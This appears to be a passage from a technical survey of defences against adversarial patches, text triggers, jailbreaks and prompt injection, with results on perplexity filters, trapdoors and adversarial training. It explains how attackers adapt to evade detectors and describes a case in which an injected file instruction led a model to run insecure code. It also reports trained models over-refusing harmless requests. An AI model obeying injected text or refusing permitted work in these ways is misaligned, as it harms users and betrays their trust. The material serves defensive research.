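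Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer. For questions that need more than one, they suggest splitting the question into steps, so that the model might first identify a director and then look up that director's birthplace. Each step could have its own vote, but the final answer would be certifiable only if both steps were. The best certification rate on RealtimeQA short answers was 38%. If each step had that chance of certification, independently of the other, the defence could certify about 14% of two-step questions.

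## Detecting and removing patches and triggers

Masking and voting work without locating the attack, but they hide part of every input, even harmless ones. A defender can instead look for the patch or trigger, remove it and pass the rest of the input to the model. Unlike the certified detectors described earlier, most of these methods have no proof of robustness, so the best evidence for them is their performance against attackers who know how they work.

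### What patch detectors look for

Some patch detectors rely on simple differences between optimised patches and ordinary pictures. LGS looks for areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and smooths them. Jedi looks for areas with high entropy, where entropy measures how unpredictable the pixel values are. An area split evenly between two shades of grey has an entropy of 1 bit per pixel, while one where all 256 shades are equally common has 8 bits per pixel. Zmask looks for the unusually strong activity that patches tend to cause inside the network.

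Other detectors learn what to look for. Adyolo and NAPGuard find patches much as an object detector finds cars. SAC uses a segmentation network to decide which pixels belong to the patch. PAD also uses segmentation, but it looks for areas whose content doesn't fit their surroundings. NutNet and DIFFender use generative models trained to produce ordinary images to find areas that differ from such images.

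Once a defence has found the patch, it can smooth the area, blank it out or fill it in. A diffusion model, such as the one in DIFFender, can generate plausible content for the gap. But *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that painting the area black generally works well.

### Eleven defences in one test

Earlier evaluations of these defences used different attacks, patch positions and measures of success, so their results were hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences under the same conditions. They used 13 attack methods against 11 object detectors to make 94 universal patches, and produced 94,000 attacked images. In the main test, the patches were meant to hide people from the detector.

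The table shows the average precision for detecting people, which falls when the detector misses someone or reports a person who isn't there. The lowest score is for the worst combination of attack and object detector.

| Defence | Mean score | Lowest score | Against attackers who knew the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | not given | not applicable |
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% | Weakened, more than DIFFender |
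| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% | Largely unaffected |
| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 46.9% | Weakened |
| LGS | 71.6% | 29.6% | Weakened by smoother patches |
| Adyolo | 63.1% | 26.6% | Weakened |
| SAC | 60.9% | 20.6% | Easily bypassed |
| Jedi | 58.9% | 19.0% | Relatively robust |
| Zmask | 56.7% | 6.4% | Relatively robust |
| DIFFender | 56.2% | 12.0% | Less affected than NutNet |

The other two defences were certified. In a separate single-patch test, they scored about 69% to 71%, while PAD and NutNet scored 85% to 87%, though the attack wasn't designed to get past PAD or NutNet.

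A defence can be useful without locating the patch accurately. NAPGuard was the best at locating patches, but NutNet, which was only average at this, restored more of the object detector's performance. Zheng and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should judge a defence by what the detector finds afterwards.

PAD scored well, but it took about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a car. On photographs of printed patches taken at different distances and angles, several defences that had scored lower than PAD on digital images outperformed it. PAD still found the patches, but it often mistook people for patches and removed them too.

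Most of the defences did poorly against patches that resemble ordinary pictures, such as a drawing of a dog. NAPGuard raised the score from 37% to 79% against one conventional attack, but only from 73% to 81% against a natural-looking patch, and SAC made no difference against the latter. The natural-looking patch did much less harm, which left less to recover, so the small gains make the defences look less effective than they were.

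Zheng and colleagues think the learned defences fail because natural-looking patches are unlike the ones used to train them. Earlier researchers had blamed the patches' lack of fine, sharp detail, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between the two kinds of patch. Retraining three defences on the new collection raised their scores by about 15 points on average, which supports the idea that the training patches were the problem. The gains were uneven on attacks left out of training. Against one of these, SAC's score rose from 4% to 71%, while Adyolo's rose only from 18% to 22%.

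Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Lag, RAG*, avoid retraining by keeping a database of known patches. Their system divides a picture into a grid, finds the stored patches that most resemble each part, and shows them to a vision-language model, which decides whether the picture contains an attack. With Gemini 2.0, the system was right on 94% to 98% of photographs of real scenes with printed patches, depending on patch size, when given four worked examples, and on 56% to 63% without them. The defender can add a new patch to the database as soon as someone discovers it, but the main experiments used existing attacks, not patches designed to look unlike the stored ones.

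### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who knows how a detector works can add a second goal to the patch search, so that the patch misleads the model and also evades the detector. LGS detects patches by their sharp changes between pixels, so the attacker can penalise those changes during the search. The resulting patch is smoother but still works, because it doesn't need sharp changes to mislead the model.

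Jedi and Zmask were harder to evade because they detect properties that seem to be part of how patches work. When Zheng and colleagues made patches with lower entropy or weaker internal activity, the patches also became less harmful. This robustness is of limited value because neither defence was very effective to start with.

PAD's robustness is harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to PAD's large segmentation model, which makes it hard for an attacker to compute useful gradients, and they give a similar reason for DIFFender, whose output is partly random. If they are right, a patch that defeats either defense is hard to find but may still exist. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, note that image filters have often stalled the attacker's search in this way, and that attackers with full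 access could get past them by changing the search procedure. PAD may therefore fail against a better attack.

### Perplexity

A detector for text can use a language model's estimate of how probable each token is. For a text of t tokens, the perplexity is

exp( −(1/t) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)] ),

where each p is the probability that the model gives to a token after reading the ones before it. This is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. If four tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. If each token has a probability of 1/1,000, as could happen with gibberish, the perplexity is 1,000.

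Averaging over a long text can hide a short trigger. Suppose 90 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 4 and a 10-token trigger has a perplexity of 1,000. The perplexity of the whole text is only about 7. A windowed filter solves this by calculating perplexity separately for short stretches of text and flagging any stretch whose perplexity is too high. This also shows the defender roughly where the trigger is.

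Language models are trained to predict ordinary text, so a chat model already provides the probabilities that the filter needs. This gives text an advantage over images, where a patch detector usually has to learn what patches look like or use a special model of ordinary pictures.

Jain and colleagues tested the filter on Zou and colleagues' 20-token suffixes. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity found among ordinary harmful requests, so that any alarm would be due to the suffix. Across five chat models, the plain filter missed at most 1% of attacks, and a filter with 10-token windows missed none. But on average, the plain filter flagged 6% of harmless instructions and the windowed one flagged 9%, reaching 16% with one model. Jain and colleagues consider these rates too high to justify rejecting flagged prompts outright and suggest passing them to another defence.

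*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) examined which harmless prompts cause false alarms. Code, mathematics, misspellings and languages other than English tended to raise perplexity, especially in short prompts. Some ordinary prompts had ten times the perplexity of the attacks. By contrast, twenty exclamation marks in a row had very low perplexity, because repetition is easy to predict.

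Most ordinary prompts with extreme scores were very short, while prompts with a suffix are fairly long. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length, which largely removed the false alarms. It caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks, but none of the 23 prompts people wrote to get around a model's safety training. The machine-made attacks in the training and test data came from the same program, so the classifier might do worse on suffixes of other lengths.

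### Evading a perplexity filter

Jain and colleagues also let the attacker adapt, using the same approach that defeats LGS. The attacker minimised

(1 − α) × (loss for the harmful reply) + α × (loss for perplexity),

where a larger α puts more weight on looking normal. With α at 0.1, the attacks almost always passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At higher values, the suffix no longer helped the attacker at all. Shortening it to 10 tokens worked better. These suffixes succeeded in 52% of cases, and 32% of them passed the windowed filter.

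Under the same kind of penalty, an image attacker can smooth a patch a little at a time, while the token search had trouble finding any string that met both goals. Jain and colleagues warned that better search methods might find such strings, and token searches have improved considerably since 2023.

Song and colleagues had already found fluent triggers in 2020 with a different search method, which used a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. The attacker changes the numbers in small steps, as if they were pixels, and keeps them close to their starting values so that the generator still produces reasonable English. The search runs from 256 starting points and picks the phrase with the best combination of low classifier accuracy and low loss under GPT-2.

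The trigger "the accident forced the empty windows shut down" cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 89% to 27%. A gibberish trigger of the same length cut it to 16%. On the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, Song and colleagues found triggers that were more probable under GPT-2 than the real sentences were. Any perplexity threshold low enough to catch those triggers would also flag much of the genuine text.

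Later attacks gave similar results. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that the BEAST attack raised the average perplexity of only 9 out of 21 texts, and concludes that a perplexity filter isn't practical on its own. *Someone Hid It* (2026) describes an attack on search systems that use a language model to rank documents. The attack raised the perplexity of every document it altered, but none exceeded the highest perplexity among the roughly 50,000 originals, and most weren't among the 100 highest.

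Plain instructions look normal without a special search. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes tests of injected text designed to make Google's Gemini models send the user's private information to the attacker. A perplexity filter set to flag 1% of harmless emails caught 75% of the triggers that contained random tokens, but none of the readable ones written by another model.

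The same report tested other detectors on Gemini 2.0. Each trigger had to work on many conversations that the attacker hadn't seen, so these were universal attacks. The table gives the success rate of the best of three attack methods.

| Detector | Attacks not designed for it | Attacks optimised against it |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection, in which a model checks for an attack | 44.2% | 66.2% |
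| Classifier for retrieved text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User instruction classifier | 0.4% | 3.0% |

In two of the rows, the attacks optimised against the detector did worse than the ones that ignored it. The adaptive search must have missed triggers that would have worked, since an attacker who knows about the detector could always use the ordinary attack. The 14.8% therefore greatly understates the risk. Only the user instruction classifier did well in both columns, and its 3% could be an underestimate for the same reason.

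The classifier for retrieved text also raised many false alarms. In tests with an earlier Gemini model, it flagged 82% of harmless emails. The test used spam, and its many requests to click or reply may have made the emails look like injections.

A detector can also use the model's attention, which successful suffixes tend to capture. On the smaller model Gemma 2, such a detector caught 87% of the triggers with random tokens and 69% of the readable ones, but it also flagged 10% of harmless inputs. It therefore detects readable triggers better than a perplexity filter does, but it isn't reliable enough to use alone.

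### Trapdoors

A defender can also plant weaknesses for an attacker to find. In 2019, Shan and colleagues applied the idea of a honeypot, a decoy that attracts intruders, to image classifiers. They planted random patterns called trapdoors during training and recorded the internal activity that each one caused in the classifier. An attacker looking for an easy way to fool the classifier would tend to find a trapdoor, and the defender could then recognise the attack because it caused similar activity.

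DARCY, which Le and colleagues developed, adapts this to text triggers. It works as follows:

1. For each label, choose several trapdoor words. To protect the label "positive", for example, the defender might choose "queen gambit".
2. Add these words to some of the negative reviews in the training data and label the results positive.
3. Train the classifier on these reviews together with the normal ones.
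4. Train a small second network to recognise, from the classifier's last layer, when a text contains a trapdoor.

The classifier now has a planted weakness that is easier to find than its natural ones. A trigger search that minimizes the loss usually ends at a trapdoor word or one with a similar embedding. Because the trigger may be only similar to a trapdoor word, DARCY needs the second network and can't just check for exact matches.

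Le and colleagues tested DARCY on three types of classifier and four collections of text. Against the ordinary trigger search, it caught up to 99% of attacks, usually with fewer than 2% false alarms, and the classifier's performance on normal text changed by less than one percentage point. They then gave the attacker more knowledge or a better search:

- An attacker who skipped the 20 best words at every step could avoid a single trapdoor about half the time or more in most tests. With five trapdoors per label, DARCY caught 85% to 100% of attacks, with false alarms on 0.1% to 9.3% of normal texts.
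- An attacker who knew about the trapdoors and built a copy of the second network could reduce detection almost to zero if there was only one trapdoor per label. With ten or more, DARCY still caught over 98%.
- An attacker with access to the real second network could search for triggers that it didn't recognise. Detection then fell sharply, however many trapdoors there were.

A later trigger attack has since evaded DARCY.

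The image version already had a similar problem, because attackers could identify its trapdoors after several queries. Le and colleagues think text may be safer in this respect, since the trigger search kept finding the same few trapdoors and left the others hidden. The idea therefore transferred quite well from images to text, along with its main weakness, that the detector has to stay secret. The defense also works only against attackers who search for weaknesses in the model, because someone who writes a plain instruction never encounters the trapdoor.

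### How suspicious people find altered text

People may notice an attack that a program misses. Tonni, Faustini and Dras, in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, collected 3,715 ratings of sentences from film reviews. Some sentences were original, and others had been changed by one of four attack programs, which either introduced typing errors or replaced words. Raters scored each sentence from 1 (very confident that a person wrote it and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it).

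Raters gave a 4 or 5 to 27% of the altered sentences and 17% of the originals, so they could barely tell them apart. In an earlier study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, raters who chose between "human-written" and "computer-altered" suspected 60% of the altered texts and 21% of the originals. Tonni and colleagues point out that their own figure for altered sentences rises to 71% if every score above 1 counts as suspicion. But the figure for originals then rises to 61%, so this doesn't show that raters were any better at spotting alterations.

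Warning people didn't help much either. When Tonni and colleagues told a new group that most of the sentences had been altered, the average score rose for both kinds, and the gap between them shrank from 0.37 to 0.22 points.

A gibberish trigger is much easier to see than the small changes those attacks made to individual sentences. In a study by Song and colleagues, people judged 83% of real texts to be natural, compared with 44% of texts with a fluent trigger and 23% with a gibberish one. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), 16 expert annotators who knew about the possible attacks looked for signs of them in language models' answers. Detection rates didn't vary much between annotators, which suggests that whether people notice an attack depends more on the attack than on the reader.

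A trigger is also easier to miss in a long text. Le and colleagues asked 78 people to rate the readability of news articles with and without a three-token trigger. The average rating stayed at 7.4 out of 10 for 250-word articles and fell only from 7.4 to 7.0 for 500-word articles. These readers weren't looking for an attack, and people reading the news probably aren't either. In many systems, nobody reads the text before the model processes it.

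### The cost of removing the wrong thing

If a patch detector wrongly removes a small area of a photograph, the rest usually still shows what the picture is about. This may be why NutNet could protect object detectors so well without locating patches very accurately. Removing the wrong pixels generally does harm only when they cover something important, as when PAD removed people.

A single deleted word can reverse a text. Without "not", the sentence "Do not give this medicine to children" becomes dangerous advice. Perplexity is also a poor guide to which words are safe to delete. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives three short sentences with their perplexities under GPT-2:

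| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 |
| This film is bad | 237 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

A filter with a threshold of 500 would flag the harmless typing error but pass the sentence with the opposite meaning. It might also delete an unfamiliar drug name or an unusual dose because these are hard to predict from the surrounding words, even though such information is often the reason for writing the sentence.

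Filling the gap doesn't solve this problem. A language model could complete "The bridge opened in" with a plausible year, but that year may be wrong. A generative image model has the same difficulty with a missing digit on a speed-limit sign. It does better with missing grass or part of a dog, because the rest of the picture gives enough information or because the exact details don't matter.

A defender can have another model paraphrase the text instead of deleting parts of it. The paraphrase should keep the meaning but lose the exact tokens that a gibberish trigger depends on. In the Gemini tests, triggers with random tokens succeeded only 5% of the time against this defence, even when the attacker optimised them against it. The best readable triggers succeeded 95% of the time, because a paraphrase that keeps a document's meaning also keeps any instructions in it.

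## Training models on patches, perturbations and triggers

An injected instruction can survive both detection and paraphrasing, in which case the model itself has to handle it correctly. Adversarial training tries to teach the model to do this, using attacked inputs paired with the right answers. It provides no proof of robustness, so its results hold only for the attacks that researchers tried. But the trained model runs at its usual speed and processes the whole input.

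### The min-max problem

Let w be the model's parameters, S the perturbation set and L(w, x, s) the model's loss on input x after change s. Adversarial training tries to

minimise over w: average over x of [max over s in S of L(w, x, s)].

Every update to w changes which attack is the most damaging, so in principle the defender has to solve the inner problem again at each training step. If an image attack takes seven gradient steps, each training step takes eight forward and backward passes instead of one, seven to build the attack and one to update w.

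A defender who expects only universal attacks can swap the order:

minimise over w: max over s in S of [average over x of L(w, x, s)].

A model needs less robustness to resist universal perturbations than to resist ones tailored to each input, because the universal ones can never do more damage. But they are harder to find, since a perturbation that works on new images has to be computed from many images. Mummadi and colleagues think repeating this at every training step would take far too much computation.

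### Shortcuts for universal perturbations

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, avoid the inner search by keeping a single perturbation for the whole of training. For each batch of images, the method does two things:

1. It adds the current perturbation to the images and updates the model's parameters to lower the loss.
2. It moves the perturbation one step in the direction that raises the loss, then clips it to the size limit.

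The perturbation never resets to zero, so it improves alongside the model. This method takes twice as much computation as ordinary training. A faster version updates the model and the perturbation from the same backward pass, which adds almost no computation.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10, with each pixel changing by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. It gives training compute as an approximate multiple of what ordinary training uses.

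| Training | Cost | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Tailored attacks, one step each | 2 | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Tailored attacks, seven steps each | 8 | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| One universal perturbation | 2 | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| One universal perturbation, cheaper version | 1 | 93.5% | 86.1% |

Training on the universal perturbation gave better results than training on strong attacks tailored to each image, with a quarter of the computation. But the protection is narrow. When Shafahi and colleagues attacked the same kind of model with perturbations tailored to each image, its accuracy was only 17.2%.

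The method also worked on ImageNet with changes of up to 10, a size at which nobody had managed to train a model to resist tailored attacks. It raised the accuracy of AlexNet, an early image network, under universal attack from 3.9% to 42.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 56.4% to 49.5%. The version that needs less compute reached only 28.3% under attack, so using it reduced robustness more here than on CIFAR-10.

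Mummadi and colleagues doubt that a perturbation updated once per step can keep up with a changing model. They propose shared adversarial training, which computes new perturbations for every batch but makes groups of images share them. A batch of 64 images in groups of 16, for example, gets four perturbations, each computed in several gradient steps to mislead its whole group. This takes about as much computation as tailoring a perturbation to each of the 64 images, because one pass over the batch provides all the gradients either way. The groups are too small to produce good universal perturbations, but training on shared perturbations is closer to defending against universal ones than training on tailored perturbations is.

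The method lowered accuracy by no more than 5%. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, an attacker then needed a universal perturbation about three times as strong to cause a given error rate. When the task was to label every pixel of a street scene, the perturbation had to be about five times as strong, which made it clearly visible.

Both groups also cap the loss that any one image can contribute. Suppose one perturbation lowers the probability of the right label to 0.0001 on one image in ten and leaves it at 0.9 on the rest. Its average loss is about 1.02. Another perturbation lowers the probability to 0.4 on all ten images, which could be enough to change every label, but its average loss is only 0.92. An uncapped search would select the first. Mummadi and colleagues cap each image's loss at about 1.6, its value when the right label has a probability of 0.2. This reduces the first perturbation's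 average loss to 0.26, so the search selects the second.

*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) observes that a few features dominate a network's hidden layers when a universal perturbation is present. It retrains an existing network to suppress this effect and reports lower attack success with little change in clean accuracy. The result fits the evidence that universal perturbations act as dominant features.

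### Training on patches

For patches, the inner search also has to choose a position. Kimhi and colleagues' patch worked much more often at the best position in an image than at a random one, so training on random positions would often show the model a weak attack. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) optimised each patch's position as well as its pixels. Training on these patches made networks much more robust on CIFAR-10 and German road signs without reducing accuracy on clean images.

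Training on faint noise usually does reduce clean accuracy. This difference may arise because noise alters every pixel, so a robust model has to stop using fine detail anywhere in the picture. A patch leaves most of the picture intact, and the model can learn to rely on the intact part.

Making strong patches is still slow. *Incremental Patch Generation* (2025) speeds it up considerably and uses the resulting patches to train object detectors.

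### Attacking embeddings instead of tokens

The inner search takes much more computation for text. R2D2, an early method for chat models, trains on suffixes found with Zou and colleagues' token search. Keeping old suffixes and improving them a little at a time reduces the computation, but each attacked example still needs 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced the token search with small changes to embeddings. If a harmful request has tokens v₁ to vₙ with embeddings E(v₁) to E(vₙ), the model receives

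E(v₁) + δ₁, …, E(vₙ) + δₙ, where every δᵢ has length at most ε.

The attack uses ten gradient steps to find the changes that make a harmful reply most likely. Training then makes a refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely on the attacked request. A third part of the loss rewards good answers to ordinary requests, because otherwise the model could learn to refuse everything.

One training step took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2. R2D2's batches were four times as large, so the difference per example is a factor of about 120. Almost all of that difference comes from tokens being discrete.

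However, the perturbations in this training don't match those of a suffix attack. The training inserts no tokens and moves each embedding by at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length, while an attacker who adds a suffix inserts new tokens and chooses them freely. It is the text equivalent of training an image model on faint noise to resist patches. No inequality relates the two sets of perturbations, so only experiments can show whether the robustness extends to real tokens.

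Xhonneux and colleagues tested five small chat models with 40 harmful requests, and the training made all of them more robust on average against three attacks that use real text. Results were least consistent for PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against Zephyr-7B with this training, compared with 40% against the same type of model trained with R2D2, but PAIR still often worked against two of the other models. A variant of the method stopped all three attacks on one model, Phi-3-Mini.

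The same training without the embedding attacks did not improve robustness. Models with a lower loss under embedding attacks also had a lower loss under token attacks (correlation 0.99), but the reported p-value implies that this comparison included only four models.

Both methods also made models sensitive to the style of a request. The harmful requests in the training data were mostly commands, and the R2D2 model learned to refuse "Tell me a story" while answering dangerous questions that began with "Could you please". Xhonneux and colleagues noticed the same tendency in their own models.

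### Requests in other words

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, tested how far robustness from training on embedding attacks extends, counting a request as broken if any one of several attacks succeeded. Their own method first rephrases the harmful request, using persuasion strategies such as an appeal to authority, and then perturbs the embeddings of the new version. The second step takes as little compute as before, but it now starts from many different phrasings. The table gives attack success rates on 40 requests. The "any" columns cover six attacks and the plain request.

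| Training | Llama 3 8B: suffix | Llama 3 8B: PAIR | Llama 3 8B: any | Qwen2.5 14B: suffix | Qwen2.5 14B: PAIR | Qwen2.5 14B: any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 47.5% | 67.5% | 90% | 70% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Embedding attacks only | 7.5% | 70% | 82.5% | 5% | 72.5% | 92.5% |
| Rephrased requests only | 52.5% | 22.5% | 70% | 67.5% | 50% | 85% |
| MixAT | 22.5% | 2.5% | 25% | 5% | 7.5% | 15% |
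| MixAT with some suffixes | 2.5% | 7.5% | 15% | 2.5% | 5% | 5% |

Training on embedding attacks made the models resist optimised suffixes but hardly helped against PAIR. Training on rephrased requests had roughly the opposite effect. Embedding attacks therefore deal well with the problem that tokens are discrete, but they miss requests that keep their meaning in quite different words. Such requests lie far away in embedding space, outside the small ball around the original wording.

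Adding real suffixes to a tenth of the training mix helped further, but it raised the estimated cost for Llama 3 from about $8 to $64. All these methods also made the models overcautious. Llama 3 originally complied with 98% of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with 48% after training on embedding attacks and 40% after MixAT. Part of the improvement in safety may therefore come from refusing anything that looks suspicious.

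Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that even MixAT covers too few ways of phrasing a request. They point out that a model can refuse an elaborate optimised attack but comply when someone translates the request into another language or puts it in the past tense. In their view, earlier methods searched thoroughly around each training request but started from too few requests.

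Their method, DAT, uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a document. It can therefore start from a harmful reply and generate requests that might have led to it, whereas an ordinary language model writes a reply to a given request. For each of about 100 harmful topics, the researchers generated 1,000 requests and kept the 16 that worked best against the undefended model. They then trained that model on the selected requests, with embedding attacks added.

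They tested the trained versions of Llama 3 8B with five attacks. At least one attack succeeded on 88% of requests when the model had trained on embedding attacks alone, on 77% with MixAT including suffixes, and on 36% with DAT. Using 16 generated requests per topic instead of one lowered the strongest attack's success rate from 54% to 22%, which supports the argument that variety matters. Embedding attacks were still necessary in training, because without them an attack that makes many random changes to a prompt succeeded 88% of the time.

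But the attack responsible for the difference used a diffusion model to generate requests, and DAT had trained on prompts of the same kind. The attack succeeded 77% of the time against MixAT and 32% against DAT. Against the other four attacks, MixAT did about as well as DAT or slightly better. The main comparison didn't include translated or past-tense requests. The results show a clear gap in MixAT's training, but they are weaker evidence that DAT would resist an unfamiliar kind of rewording.

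This problem hardly arises for patches and universal perturbations, because the attacker adds the same pattern to whatever picture the camera takes. But someone who wants harmful information can choose the whole request, including its wording. They have this freedom because one meaning can be expressed in many ways, and they would still have it if token searches took no compute.

### Training on short suffixes

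The defender also has to decide how long the training attacks should be. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that short ones are enough. They prove a bound on the model's error under attack that has the form

terms unrelated to attack length + constant × N² × (√M_test / M_train)⁴,

where M_train and M_test are the lengths of the attack in training and in testing, and N is the length of the clean input. If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, the defender only needs to double the length used in training to keep the bound the same. By this measure, a model trained on 20 tokens should cope with 120 tokens about as well as a model trained on 8 tokens copes with 20.

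The theorem concerns a much simpler system than a chat model: a single attention layer, without the softmax function, that performs linear regression. The input is a list of N worked examples, each a vector with its correct numerical answer, followed by a new vector whose answer the model must predict. The attacker appends M more examples and can shift each of their vectors by a limited distance. The limit is comparable to the length of the vectors, to imitate replacing one token with another. The proof also assumes that the model trains on an upper bound of the true loss, and that the attack isn't much longer than the clean input.

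Fu and colleagues then trained five chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the attack success rate by at least 30% in every experiment, including those with 120-token suffixes. When training and testing used the same attack method, success rates in all five models rose with the ratio of the square root of the test suffix length to the training suffix length, with correlations above 0.7. When testing used a different method, the relationship was often weak, in some cases because training had reduced the success rate almost to zero.

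These correlations don't confirm the square root specifically, because any quantity that rises with the length of the test suffix and falls with the length of the training suffix would probably correlate with success too. Using shorter suffixes also saves only a modest amount of training time. Training Vicuna-7B took 13.8 hours with 20 tokens and 20.4 hours with 50. Longer training suffixes didn't improve resistance to rewording. PAIR, which rewords requests, succeeded against Vicuna on 84% of requests before training, 42% after training on 20 tokens and 55% after training on 50.

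Whether patch size follows a similar rule seems to be an open question. The attacker in the proof moves vectors continuously, so the discreteness of tokens is no reason to expect images to behave differently. A vision transformer processes a patch as a block of M small squares, so a square patch is √M squares long on each side. If the same rule held, doubling the patch's side, which quadruples its area, would require only doubling the area of the training patches.

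But the theorem's attacker adds examples without changing the original ones, much as a suffix adds text to a prompt, while a patch replaces part of the picture. Any such rule for patches could therefore hold only while enough of the object remains visible. Researchers could test this by training on several patch sizes and attacking with larger ones, as Fu and colleagues did with suffixes.

### Stronger training against prompt injection

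Defending against prompt injection requires a different kind of training, because the model should carry on with the user's task instead of refusing. Meta-SecAlign, the best earlier open method, trains a model on pairs of replies to a document containing an injected command, where the good reply performs the user's task and the bad one obeys the injection. A model trained this way obeyed only 2.2% of injections in a fixed attack on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. It failed most of the time when attackers could adapt.

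Chen and colleagues trace part of this failure to the training target. Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation, a standard method that compares the model with a reference copy to stop it from changing too much. The reference is the undefended model given the attacked document, so it tends to follow the injected instructions. Their replacement, SecPO, gives the reference the clean document instead, so it behaves as their ideal model would.

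For one training example, let g be the log-probability of the good reply minus that of the bad reply, as the model in training reads the attacked document. Let r be the same difference for the reference. Both methods use the loss

−log σ(β × (g − r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)),

and β is a constant, 0.1 in these experiments. Only r differs between them. The size of the update for each example is proportional to σ(−β × (g − r)), so it shrinks as g rises above r.

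Suppose the undefended model strongly prefers the bad reply on the attacked document, with r = −40, and the good one on the clean document, with r = 100. Training has so far raised g to 20. Under the old method, β × (g − r) is 6 and the update is only 0.2% of its maximum size, so this example has almost stopped changing the model. Under SecPO, the value is −8 and the update is still more than 99.9% of its maximum size. In a comparison on the same data, the old method lowered the average log-probability of the bad reply to about −400, while SecPO lowered it to about −700.

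The other change was to train on strong attacks. For each example, a language model proposed eight injections, and a second model scored how well each one worked against the current version of the model being trained. The first model used this feedback to improve the injections, and after 30 rounds the best of the 240 attempts went into the training data. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Chen and colleagues then reused the injections to train Qwen3.6-27B, without searching again.

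To test the result, they attacked 80 combinations of a user task and an injected task from AgentDojo, with up to 800 attempts at each. The attacks succeeded on 81.3% of the combinations against the undefended Qwen model, 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against SecPO. The SecPO figure is based on seven successes, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 17%. After training, the model completed 90.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 89.7% before.

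On a separate set of instructions, training on strong attacks lowered the attack success rate against Qwen from 93.7% to 60.9%, and the new target lowered it further to 13.3%. For Llama, the rate fell from 89.1% to 29.2% and then to 12.3%. The test used a different search method from the training, but in both cases a language model wrote readable injections.

The success of the reused injections is somewhat surprising, because Dékány and colleagues found that preparing all the attacks in advance on the original model, instead of renewing them during training, doubled the rate at which at least one attack succeeded. Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen on fixed injections, but their search had produced these against a Llama model that was becoming steadily harder to attack. This may have made them more useful than attacks on an undefended model.

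The embedding shortcut was much less successful for this task. Chen and colleagues inserted ten adjustable vectors into each injection and tried six versions of the training, using the old target. The resulting models obeyed 2.2% to 7.0% of injections in fixed attacks, compared with 1.8% after training on plain text. Some also lost a good deal of general ability. Chen and colleagues didn't test these models against adaptive attacks, where the method might still help.

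Most injections that still worked against SecPO presented the attacker's task as a necessary part of the user's task. In one case, the user wanted to repair a software environment, and the attacker had written in a project file that the tests would pass only if the model also wrote and ran insecure code. The model wrote and ran it. The training examples had given the model a clear choice between two tasks, and that choice is harder to make when one task seems to be part of the other.

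### From written injections to images

SecPO's training used only text, but Chen and colleagues also tested the model on pictures of documents. They used an attack called Repeat-After-Me, which writes an instruction on the picture and keeps improving the wording, with up to 1,600 attempts per case. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against three versions of Qwen3.6-27B.

| Attacker's goal | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
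|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal private information | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Make a harmful tool call | 96% | 77% | 0% |
| Misuse an agent called OpenClaw | 80% | 92% | 0% |

The SecPO model also answered 95.2% of ordinary questions about the documents correctly, compared with 96.0% for the undefended model, so it hadn't become safe by ignoring text in pictures.

This is direct evidence that a defence trained on text can protect against attacks through images. Text-only training doesn't guarantee this protection, because Meta-SecAlign was also trained only on text and gave almost none. It was nearly as weak against adaptive injections in text, which suggests that the model handles a command in much the same way whether it arrives as tokens or pixels.

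However, the attack depended on the model reading the words, so only resistance to commands carried over. Chen and colleagues didn't test pictures with optimised noise or patches. In Fort's experiments with CLIP, faint noise overrode a written label, which gives little reason to expect the same protection against such pictures.
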